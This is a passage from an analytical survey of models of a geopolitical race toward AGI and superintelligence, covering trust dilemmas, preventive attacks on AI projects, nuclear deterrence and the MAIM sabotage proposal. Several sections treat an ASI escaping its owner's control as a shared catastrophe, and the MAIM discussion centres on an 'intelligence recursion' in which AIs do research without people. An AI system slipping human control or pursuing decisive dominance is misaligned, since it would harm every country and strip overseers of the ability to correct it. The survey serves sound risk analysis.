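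Katzke and Futerman see little need for enforcement and contrast their view with Eliezer Yudkowsky's call in *TIME* for a willingness to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. In a trust dilemma, a state that expects others to comply has no reason to cheat, so airstrikes should be unnecessary. This holds only if both governments believe the dangers are real. A government that thinks ASI is easy to control might expect a payoff of 12 from racing alone, and an agreement with it would have to be backed by a threat.

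Players cannot attack each other in this game, but Katzke and Futerman use the risk of war to argue for its low payoffs. They say the United States could race without a significant risk of great-power war only under one of three conditions. The first is that its adversaries have not noticed the importance of ASI, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The second is that it hides its progress, which they consider unlikely. The third is that China thinks its own chance of winning is good enough to make an attack unnecessary, which would require a very close race with no time to spare for safety. If they are right, a very close race is the least likely to provoke an attack, but *Racing to the Precipice* finds that the leader is also least careful in such a race.

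### Does a worse catastrophe slow the race?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, the size of the danger determines which game two states are playing. Each state chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Whoever gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm of size *c* when AGI arrives. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is less than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and a trust dilemma if *c* is greater.

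Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 100 (*A*), losing is worth 20 (*B*), and a state that holds back while its rival accelerates has a 30% chance of being first (*x* = 0.3). Accelerating alone then raises a state's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Since winning is worth 80 points more than losing, that increase is worth 16 points. If the shared harm from acceleration is below 16, each state accelerates whatever the other does. If it is above 16, neither state gains by accelerating alone once both are holding back, so mutual restraint is stable.

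The cost *c* covers misuse of AGI, loss of control and instability between great powers. In the model, war is therefore part of a loss that both states suffer but neither chooses to cause. Because the states incur this loss only when AGI arrives, the model also cannot represent an attack meant to prevent its arrival.

Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. The states can then agree that if either accelerates, both will from then on. Suppose *c* is 10, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, ignoring what the states earn from AI along the way. Permanent restraint is worth 60 to each state. A state that breaks the agreement gets 66 if AGI arrives in that round. If it doesn't, the rival accelerates too, and the state that broke the agreement gets 50. Neither state can expect to gain by breaking the agreement as long as the chance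 of AGI arriving within one round is below 62.5%.

A round here is the time a state needs to notice cheating and respond. Better verification shortens each round, which is why Abraham and colleagues consider verification even more important when the states can punish each other. An intelligence explosion would counteract this by increasing the progress made in each round, so an agreement that had held for ten years could fail in the last few months.

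The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar result by including the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a trust dilemma once that chance is above 10%. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, but a state that would suffer more from losing needs more confidence that its rival has stopped before it will hold back.

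Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race has begun, the prospect of a worse catastrophe does nothing to slow it. ("Preemption" here means deploying first, not attacking.) A state that waits while its rival deploys a dangerous AGI suffers the same disaster as its rival, so the harm is the same whether it deploys or waits, and only the prize affects its decision. Under some conditions, states therefore deploy even though they expect a net loss. Tan calls this set of conditions the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Smaller disasters along the way wouldn't stop the race either, because the winner would still get the whole prize. Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for the damage, or sharing the prize.

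In the RAND model, *c* also cancels out. Once the rival has accelerated, both states will suffer *c* whatever the other state does, so that state gains 16 by accelerating too, whether *c* is 10 or 10,000. A large enough danger can keep two states from starting a race, but once they are racing, it gives neither a reason to drop out on its own.

This result requires that a second reckless project add nothing to the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* instead assumes that the risk depends on the winner's own precautions. In its model, a winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time and a winner that paused to maximise safety never does, so a state that pauses might still win and keep everyone safe. The paper's formulas give three outcomes for two evenly matched states when the winner takes the whole prize and there is little uncertainty about whether ASI is possible. Both race if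 losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, they face a trust dilemma. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses even if the other races.

Tan's assumption seems more realistic when a rival is about to deploy, while the one in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* seems more realistic when either side could still finish first. If so, governments would find it easiest to stop racing early on, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

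The formulas give a different pattern when one state is far ahead. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning at equal pace, and losing control is between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which the paper calls "Subversion". In the model, the leader can respond to a reckless rival catching up only by racing as well. A real government could also attack, so its caution about ASI might lead it to try to block its rivals.

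### Models in which states can attack

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, includes attack as a possible move. The United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose sabotage, where in the other prisoner's dilemmas both race. Root then adds "wonder weapons" derived from AGI, repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible in the last version, in which dangers such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation accumulate and threaten both sides.

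In both RAND papers, restraint depends on a danger that the two states share. Repeating the game helps the states cooperate in Abraham and colleagues' model but makes them more competitive in Root's. This may be because a slower pace today does little permanent harm to a rival, whereas successful sabotage can leave the rival behind in every later round.

Mutual sabotage could remain a low-level conflict. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models the most extreme conflict, nuclear war, as a game in which two nuclear powers each choose to strike or refrain. If both refrain, each gets 0. If only one strikes, it gets −2, because its victim can still retaliate, and the victim gets −5. If both strike, each gets −4. Each state does best when neither strikes, but it will strike if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above two thirds.

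The essay uses this game to explain nuclear deterrence, but the game can also show what AI might change. Suppose AI made submarines and mobile launchers easier to find, so that retaliation was weaker and the attacker lost only 0.5 from a lone first strike. The attacker's threshold would then fall from two thirds to one third. If AI let a state gain from striking first, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and both states would strike, even if neither had built ASI or wanted to defeat the other.

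A country could also race for years, find out that it is losing, and then decide to attack. Most of these models leave that sequence out because the states either choose once, at the same time, or repeatedly choose between two speeds. Like the bargaining example, these models treat each country as a single decision-maker, although *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* mentions that America's four-year presidential election cycle may reward short-term choices.

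### Do more racers mean more wars?

Nearly all these models have two players, so they can't show whether war is more likely when many states race or when one actor tries to block the rest. Intuitively, more racers would mean more wars, and simple arithmetic partly supports this. The figures that follow are invented.

Four racing states form six pairs. If each pair has a 2% chance of war, and the pairs are independent, the chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11.4%. If one of the four becomes a blocker and the others give up racing against each other, only the three pairs between the blocker and its rivals remain. Blocking is safer only if it keeps the risk per pair below about 4%. If the blocker's demands raised the risk to 8% per pair, the chance of at least one war would be about 22%.

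Blocking compares better with racing as the number of states grows. Ten racers form 45 pairs, but a blocker and nine rivals form only nine, so the blocker could run a risk of nearly 10% per pair without making war more likely overall than in the race. With two states there is one pair in either case, so blocking reduces the chance of war only if it makes those two states less likely to fight.

However, the risk of war differs from one pair of states to another. Suppose the United States, China, Britain and France were racing, with a 10% risk of war between the first two and 0.2% for each of the other five pairs. The total risk would be 10.9%, nearly all of it from the United States and China. If the United States tried to block all its rivals, lowering the risk among the other pairs would barely reduce the total, and the attempt might raise the risk of war with China.

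Extra racers could also make each attack less attractive. A state with one rival might end the threat by destroying that rival's project, but a state with three equal rivals would remove only a third of the threat by destroying one project, and might weaken itself against the other two. In the worked example of preventive war, removing only a third of the danger would triple the threshold for fighting. A state level with its rival would then never fight, and a state in the lead would fight only if the chance of rival ASI were above 50%. If the chance of war were 6% with two racers, and 1% for each of the six pairs among four racers, the total chance with four would be about 5.9%.

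The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A single event, such as proof of an intelligence explosion, could alarm every government at once. In the extreme case, either all six pairs would go to war together or none would. The chance of any war would then be 2% instead of 11.4%, but a war would involve every state.

A blocker gives its rivals a common enemy, and they may unite against it, turning three separate confrontations into one. A strong enough alliance could make the blocker back down, but it could also encourage countries that would have given in alone to resist. Suppose the chance of war with the alliance were 8%. That is lower than the 11.4% chance of war in the original race, but the war would involve all four countries. Multiplying the probability of each possible war by the number of countries in it, then adding the results, gives 0.32 with the alliance and 0.24 in the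 original race. An alliance isn't certain to form, since each rival would prefer the others to do the fighting.

A war between two states can also spread to the others. Suppose that in the race, any war between two states has a 50% chance of drawing in the rest. The chance of a general war, meaning one among all four states, is then about 5.7%. Now suppose the blocker keeps the risk of war to 3% per pair, so the chance of at least one war is 8.7%. If any war has an 80% chance of spreading, because the other rivals expect to be next, the chance of a general war is about 7%. In this case, blocking lowers the chance of any war from about 11% to 8.7% but raises the chance of a general war.

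## Studies of preventive attack on AGI projects

States in the formal models attack whenever the payoffs favour it. A real government would first have to believe that AGI was coming, find something worth attacking, and decide that it could accept the likely response. In a RAND study, Burdette and Demelash examine when a government might decide to attack. They assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues and ask what it would mean for peace between states.

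They conclude that the probability of preventive war over AGI is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The second conclusion matters for comparing a race with a single blocker, because a state that attacks to keep its monopoly has begun to block, while one that fears a rival's monopoly is still racing.

### Four variables

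The study explains the pressure to attack with four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway (final version, quoted in Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*).

Burdette and Demelash think attacks are most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. If AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a government that is behind can hope to catch up. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the Perry World House and RAND essays, expects economies and militaries to need more than a few years to absorb AGI. He lists four advantages that its advocates have claimed it could give a state: irresistible offensive power, invulnerability to attack, explosive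 economic growth, and the ability to manipulate a rival's political system. Faster growth alone would leave a rival some years to respond, but a working shield against nuclear missiles would change the balance of power almost at once.

A state could attack data centres, chip factories, power stations, the AI models or the people who build them, but much of the damage would be temporary. If AGI depends on a few huge data centres, a small number of missiles could delay it considerably, so Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersing and hardening the sites and building spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes such resilience central to its advice to the United States. But these defences take time to build, and a rival that sees chips being moved underground may strike before the work is finished. Mueller also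 notes that a state has little reason not to try an attack that is very unlikely to succeed if it would lose almost nothing by trying, as would be true of some attacks on AI.

The methods that are least risky for the attacker may also be the least effective. A saboteur can escape punishment if the victim cannot prove who was responsible, but Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. Missiles might do more damage, but the victim would probably know who fired them, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. The risk of nuclear retaliation is a good reason to expect few wars, but it does not rule them out. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do the same to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

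Finally, the state has to expect trouble from its rival even if the state itself doesn't attack. Burdette and Demelash take this trouble to include both war and the excessive demands a rival might make once it was stronger. Britain would also fall far behind if the United States gained a monopoly on AGI, but it would have little reason to bomb a data centre in Texas, because it does not expect the Americans to threaten its survival.

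### What leaders believe

One reason to expect few preventive wars is that all four variables have to favour attack at once. If each independently had a hypothetical 40% chance of favouring attack, all four would do so together only 2.6% of the time.

The four variables probably aren't independent, because a leader's view of AGI affects at least three of them. A leader who expects AGI to transform the world will foresee a larger shift in power, fear worse demands from whoever controls AGI, and consider the downsides of an attack small by comparison. Suppose one leader in five is such a believer. Each of these three variables favours attack 80% of the time for believers and 30% for sceptics, so the average is still 40%. The chance that an attack would work is 40% for everyone. All four variables then favour attack about 20% of the time for a believer, 1% for a sceptic, and 5% overall.

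Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks this creates a dilemma for AI policy experts. Persuading governments that AI will change the world may make an attack more likely, but failing to persuade them leaves them unprepared.

There is some evidence that beliefs matter in this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. An aggressive response could be much milder than an attack.

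Leaders who are unsure how large or how close the danger is have a reason to wait. But RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which analyzes how states might react to a rival on the verge of AGI, suggests that this uncertainty could also make the pressure to attack especially strong.

### Preserving a monopoly or preventing one

Burdette and Demelash base their comparison of the two motives on three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action could lead to war. The four variables suggest why a monopolist might be more likely to attack. Before anyone has AGI, a worried government has to act on a forecast, and it may not know how close its rival is or whether AGI will matter much on the battlefield. A state that already has AGI knows from experience what it would lose if others caught up. It may also have better tools for an attack, such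 as AI that can break into the rival's networks. The bargaining example also supports this, since the leader had the lowest threshold for war.

But a monopolist also has reasons to wait. If its AI is speeding up its own research, its lead may grow without fighting. It could try to slow its rivals by cutting off their chip supply. And if a rival has nuclear weapons, the monopolist risks its own cities by attacking, just as a laggard would.

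The comparison also depends on how often each situation arises. Suppose states attack 2% of the time when a rival is approaching a monopoly and 5% of the time when they hold one themselves. If every race creates the fear of a monopoly but only 30% produce one, wars to prevent a monopoly are more common overall (2% of races against 1.5%), even though war is more likely once a state has a monopoly.

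The wording of the second conclusion changed between versions. The May 2025 working paper compared the chances of preventive *war* for the two motives. The retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares preventive *attacks*, which could include a single strike that doesn't lead to war. Both versions use "low" only for the chance of war. A reader can therefore accept both conclusions and still expect a lot of sabotage, or even an occasional missile strike.

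### The case for expecting an attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM, think rivals would carry out the threatened sabotage. Wildeford summarizes their reasoning in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, though he disputes the conclusion. The first state to build ASI could use it to improve its cyber forces and battle plans and speed up military research, perhaps until it had a decisive strategic advantage. A government that expects this may think waiting is as bad as losing a war.

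*Keep the Future Human* (2023) considers several ways a race might end. In one, a single party develops strong AGI and then stops the others. The essay expects this to mean a catastrophic war, because the participants would believe their existence was at stake.

Burdette and Demelash accept that leaders might gamble on war if they expected to be defenseless against enemies intent on destroying them. But those leaders would also have to believe that they could attack without starting a general war, which could also destroy them. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how likely leaders are to hold these beliefs, and the disagreement depends on four premises.

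| Premise | An attack on the leader is likely if | An attack on the leader is unlikely if |
|---|---|---|
| The advantage | it is decisive and permanent | it is modest, or others can soon copy it |
| Warning | the rival sees it coming in time to act | the rival notices too late or doesn't believe it |
| The attack | it would delay the project for years | the project would recover in months |
| Retaliation | the attacker expects a limited response | the attacker expects a major war |

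Some of these conditions are hard to combine. A very fast intelligence explosion could bring a decisive advantage but would give the rival little warning. A project spread over many small sites is hard to find and destroy, unlike a huge data centre.

Seeing a data centre doesn't reveal what its AI is for. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the Perry World House and RAND essays, argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors could tell them apart only with deep access to a state's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware. A rival might then be less likely to mistake a commercial project for a weapons programme, but this would do little to reassure a government that feared AGI regardless of its purpose.

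China might also not want to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders might let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what they could of the research, and expect to put the technology to better use. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI owned by a private laboratory. An attack could deprive China of the research it hoped to copy.

Mueller divides the ways to deter a preventive attack into protection, threats and reassurance. A state has to pay for most protection in advance, and adding security may slow down its own project. Protection also includes destroying the enemy's means of attack before it can use them, but between the United States and China that could itself start a major war. Threats of punishment work poorly against covert attacks, because the attacker can hope to stay anonymous. Reassurance could include an agreement to share technology, which would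 make peace more attractive to a rival.

### Could ASI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

China would have much less to fear from losing the race if it could still destroy American cities after the United States had built ASI. James Fearon, whose theory of war was the starting point for the bargaining models, argues in the Perry World House and RAND essays that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence.

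Nuclear weapons allow a state to devastate an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 2% the size of China's, but its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth would not enable a country with AGI to conquer a nuclear-armed one. To make conquest possible, AGI would have to provide either a first strike that destroyed the whole enemy arsenal or a nearly perfect defence.

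A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, at least one would survive 87% of the time. Even with a 99.9% chance for each, at least one would survive 18% of the time.

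The defender could make the task harder still by adding decoys and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. A general could also make a decision by tossing a coin in private, and no AI could predict the result. Fearon reports a suggestion that Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Manoeuvring missiles and decoys could overwhelm a missile shield, and even if the shield stopped every missile, a state could smuggle small bombs into enemy cities. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of concerns about American missile defence. Cyberattacks might disable an arsenal or its command system, but probably only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Fearon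 admits he would have no answer to an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders.

Rendall and colleagues think Fearon is too quick to discount superintelligence because people cannot conceive of it. They suggest that people who speculate about whether ASI could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if one can credit AGI with any power that physics allows, no defence is possible, and the only rational policy is to destroy AGI research everywhere, by force if necessary, because nobody could safely hold so much power.

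A superintelligence might find a weakness shared by all the launchers, such as a software flaw. The 200 attempts would then not be independent, so the odds above would not apply. But a president who ordered the attack would still have to trust an untested plan.

Timing may be a bigger problem for Fearon's argument. Fearon says new weapons require factories, trials and political decisions, which gives the defender time to respond. But countermeasures require them too. If ASI sped up these steps only for its owner, the defender could be vulnerable for a while, even if every new weapon eventually had a countermeasure.

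A state might also strike first because it wrongly fears losing its deterrent. Mueller and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, both raise this danger in their essays. Fearon considers a planned nuclear first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

If Fearon is right about deterrence, one actor trying to block all rivals could not simply order China or Russia to close its AI projects. He compares serious conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war can prevail even if its army is weaker. A blocker that would accept a 5% risk would have to back down against a target that would accept 10%, however good the blocker's AI was. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so a blocker could attack them at far less risk, unless a nuclear power protected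 them.

### Would faster development be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the Perry World House and RAND essays that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, while states are unsure what their rivals can do. States then assume the worst, and each one's efforts to protect itself alarm the others. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba under similar uncertainty. Faster development would shorten the dangerous period if other governments could track it. Kreps suggests that test results and estimates of computing power could be enough for this, without laboratories having to publish their models.

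She also expects AGI to help keep the peace. It could forecast the effects of sanctions or a blockade and warn leaders how an enemy might interpret a military move. If rival governments used similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of their actions.

A shorter period of uncertainty is safer only if the risk per year doesn't rise too much. If the chance of war is 1% a year for twenty years, the total chance is about 18%. Cutting the period to five years lowers that total only if the annual risk stays below about 4%.

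Brundage argues that hurrying would raise the annual risk. As of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if other companies did. Companies had sometimes held back a new model for many months, but by then they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. Competition between states would also speed up the automation of warfare. Brundage fears a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other and cause great harm before anyone understands what is happening. The Cold War powers had years to work out their ideas about deterrence, but AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months.

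Kreps expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years from 2025. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic suggests AGI could come much sooner, so the ambiguous period may be short whatever governments do. The openness she wants may be harder to achieve. Anthropic kept much of METR's evidence from its competitors, and a government that feared for its survival would have a stronger reason to keep secrets.

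Brundage also wants governments to be able to see what their rivals are doing. He proposes common safety and security standards, audits to check compliance, and penalties that range from cutting off chips to, in extreme cases, the threat of military action by a coalition. He distinguishes this threat from a preventive strike because the target would have broken well-defined rules. A government that had never accepted those rules might still see the coalition as a group of states trying to block its project by force.

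### A lead that might not last

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether a state needs to race. They define racing as a policy driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI before anyone else. The case for racing assumes, among other things, that AGI is feasible soon and that another state is racing or likely to start. If China has no plans to build AGI quickly, the United States has no urgent need to do so either. Rendall and colleagues, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

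The winner of the race might not dominate for long. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage could quickly erase any advantage. Brundage thinks leading companies are far from able to stop a determined state from stealing their models, so other states would be close behind, limited mainly by computing power. A lagging state that can steal the winning model has less reason to start a war by bombing the data centre where it runs.

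A short lead could have the opposite effect on the leader. A state that will stay ahead for decades can wait, but if others will catch up in six months, it has only those months to use its advantage. *Keep the Future Human* points out that a state that wants to stay ahead has to stop the others as well as get obedient AGI first. Mueller expects that a preventive attack could appeal to such a state for that reason.

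The leader would probably start with threats. Suppose a demand that a rival close its AGI project has an 80% chance of success today but only 40% in six months, when the rival will be stronger. The leader then gains by making the demand at once, and the rival gains by stalling. If the rival stalls, the leader must either attack within six months or let it catch up. A rival that foresees such an ultimatum may attack before the leader is ready to issue it. Burdette and Demelash include this fear in their fourth variable. The leader's wish to protect its monopoly can therefore give others a reason to prevent that monopoly.

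## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage rival projects

A government might give up on ASI if it expected its rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeded. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on this expectation. Every state in the race is also ready to block its rivals, and each knows that those rivals could sabotage its projects.

### The proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out this idea and argues that a government has two reasons to fear a rival that is close to ASI. The rival could use an ASI it controls to dominate everyone else, or it could lose control of the ASI, which would then threaten every country, including the rival's allies. The government therefore has a motive to stop the project whether or not it expects the rival to keep control, and a promise to use ASI peacefully would address only the first fear.

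States would escalate in steps, from espionage to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then kinetic attacks on data centres, and in the extreme case threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. An attacker that starts with mild measures gives its rival a chance to back down and finds out whether those measures are enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI powers. In a TIME article published the same week, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they said only that states "may soon enter" such a dynamic. The stronger claim is plausible if it means that large AI projects are already vulnerable to sabotage. But the threat of sabotage deters a state only if the state knows about it and changes its plans, and Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that governments don't yet operate on MAIM's principles.

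The proposal includes several measures to keep MAIM stable. States would explain the steps of escalation in advance, so that nobody mistook minor sabotage for the start of a war. They would build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and help their rivals tell dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. They would also avoid hardening their sites in ways that looked like preparation for a rush to build ASI. Eventually, inspections could replace some of the spying and a joint off-switch some of the sabotage.

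### Is the threat of failure enough?

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an attempt likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the attempt succeeds. A threat to sabotage only the AI project is a form of denial. Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses its project whether it halts voluntarily or its rivals destroy it, so it may as well keep going.

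To illustrate this objection, suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state and continued parity is worth 40. If successful sabotage only returns the state to parity, the state loses nothing by racing, so racing is the better choice unless sabotage is certain to work. If the state also loses 20 in wasted investment and damage when its bid fails, restraint is better once sabotage has more than a 75% chance of success. If that extra loss is only 5, the chance must be above 92%.

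An extra penalty of 60 would lower the threshold to 50%, so a government that doubts its ability to sabotage a project has a reason to threaten punishment as well. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis expects MAIM to drift in this direction. He argues that if states believe ASI would bring world domination, the threat of delay won't deter them, and their rivals would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which he considers much more dangerous. But he allows that a high chance of failure might deter cautious leaders even if the expected payoff favoured going ahead.

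Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM can be useful even if a state keeps racing. The state would have to spend money on protection that could have gone to research. It might choose safer methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for the riskiest ones. If it refused all talks and inspections while fortifying its data centres, others would learn something about its intentions. These benefits are real, but slowing the race and making it easier to interpret is less than the word "deterrence" suggests.

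### Where to draw the line

A state can avoid provoking sabotage only if it knows which AI activities would trigger it. MAIM's defenders most often give the example of an "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs do AI research without people. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from research in which AI assists human scientists.

Abecassis thinks this line comes too late, because a project that has crossed it may be very close to a decisive advantage. A project can also easily approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make automated research possible, creates new difficulties. A model that is better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can add to its abilities after training.

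METR's assessment of Anthropic illustrates the problem. METR had access to internal data, but its estimate still had a wide margin of error. It found that AI contributed a lot to research, but this doesn't show that the research had become fully autonomous. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge the same question from outside.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce ASI, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't require an exact limit. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could prompt a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. If talks fail to make a limit clear, early and mild sabotage can do so.

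The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing. A country that blacks out the American power grid knows what it has done, whereas a laboratory might cross a vague line without noticing. A vague line is also a bigger problem for a government that threatens to intervene than for one that threatens to retaliate. A government that threatens to retaliate can wait until somebody attacks, but one that threatens to intervene has to keep deciding, on unclear evidence, whether it is time to attack.

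Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Those are easier to monitor, and sabotage would have more time to work. But states would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, so they would be less likely to agree.

### Detection in time

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), considers how a false alarm could lead to an attack on a harmless project and how a missed warning could let a rival reach ASI. Intelligence services can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms are harder to see. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having built it with much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

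Even good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms, because real bids for dominance are likely to be rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 large projects are real bids, and that an intelligence service recognises 90% of these but also misjudges 5% of the harmless projects. It will raise the alarm over 18 real bids and 49 harmless projects, so nearly three in four alarms will be false. If it waits for a second, independent assessment with the same error rates to confirm each alarm, 87% of the confirmed alarms will be real, but it will miss about four of the 20 bids. An intelligence explosion also may not leave time for the second assessment.

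Arnold notes that the access a government needs to monitor a rival's research would also let it steal that research. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to spread false information that understates its progress. China can probably learn more about American research than the United States can about Chinese research, because American laboratories have poor security and Chinese firms work in a closed society, although many of those firms publish their models.

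Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat depends on a red line that nobody can monitor without the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can start with ordinary espionage and move to inspections later. That is possible if early spying is good enough to make the first threats believable, but Arnold doubts that it is.

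### Would sabotage work?

Wildeford and Delaney think sabotage would probably not stop a determined state, which could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Abecassis adds that developers watch training closely and keep earlier copies of a model, so if a model were corrupted, they would lose only the work since the last good copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

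Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are much more vulnerable. The most advanced projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that they are difficult to put underground. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A country could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would slow its own research.

Part of this disagreement is about the purpose of sabotage. A six-month delay fails if the aim is to prevent ASI, but succeeds if the aim is to erase a rival's four-month lead. In the second case, however, the attacker ends up two months ahead, which gives the victim the same reason to strike back. If each side keeps delaying the other equally, both slow down and the gap between them stays the same. Abecassis has seen this happen repeatedly in simulated crises, and has never seen sabotage halt development.

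A comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay defends MAIM and counts stealing a model's weights as sabotage, because theft also narrows the gap between rivals. Theft damages nothing and might provoke a milder response than an attack on a data centre. But it does little for a government that mainly fears losing control of the AI, since two states would then have the dangerous model.

### Credible threats and escalation

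A state that could sabotage its rival might hold back for fear of nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by hardening its projects, hiding their progress and promising massive retaliation for any attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a risky strategy, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed rules.

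Rehman and colleagues fear that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Because nobody would know exactly when a rival's project became dangerous, each government would watch the other with near paranoia. A state could also prevent an attack by reaching ASI first, so the threat might make it hurry.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Governments would fear a rival's ASI and misread its progress even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and agreed steps of escalation would at least give them options short of war. They also reject the charge that threats of sabotage are coercive, because they see the state seeking total dominance as the aggressor. Norms could change to reflect this view. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, but it later became accepted strategy.

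Who is right depends largely on what governments would do without MAIM. If they would attack anyway, rules for sabotage could make their behaviour less dangerous. But Mazarr, writing in early 2026, saw little sign that either the US or Chinese government expected a sudden strategic defeat. If governments would otherwise leave each other's data centres alone, a doctrine of sabotage would create a new risk.

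Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who attacked it, because a project's failure is a deterrent no matter who caused it. This is hard to reconcile with their hope that mild sabotage will communicate a limit, because a government that doesn't know who damaged its project, or why, can't tell what it should stop doing. It might mistake the damage for an accident or retaliate against the wrong country.

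### Safety for those who comply

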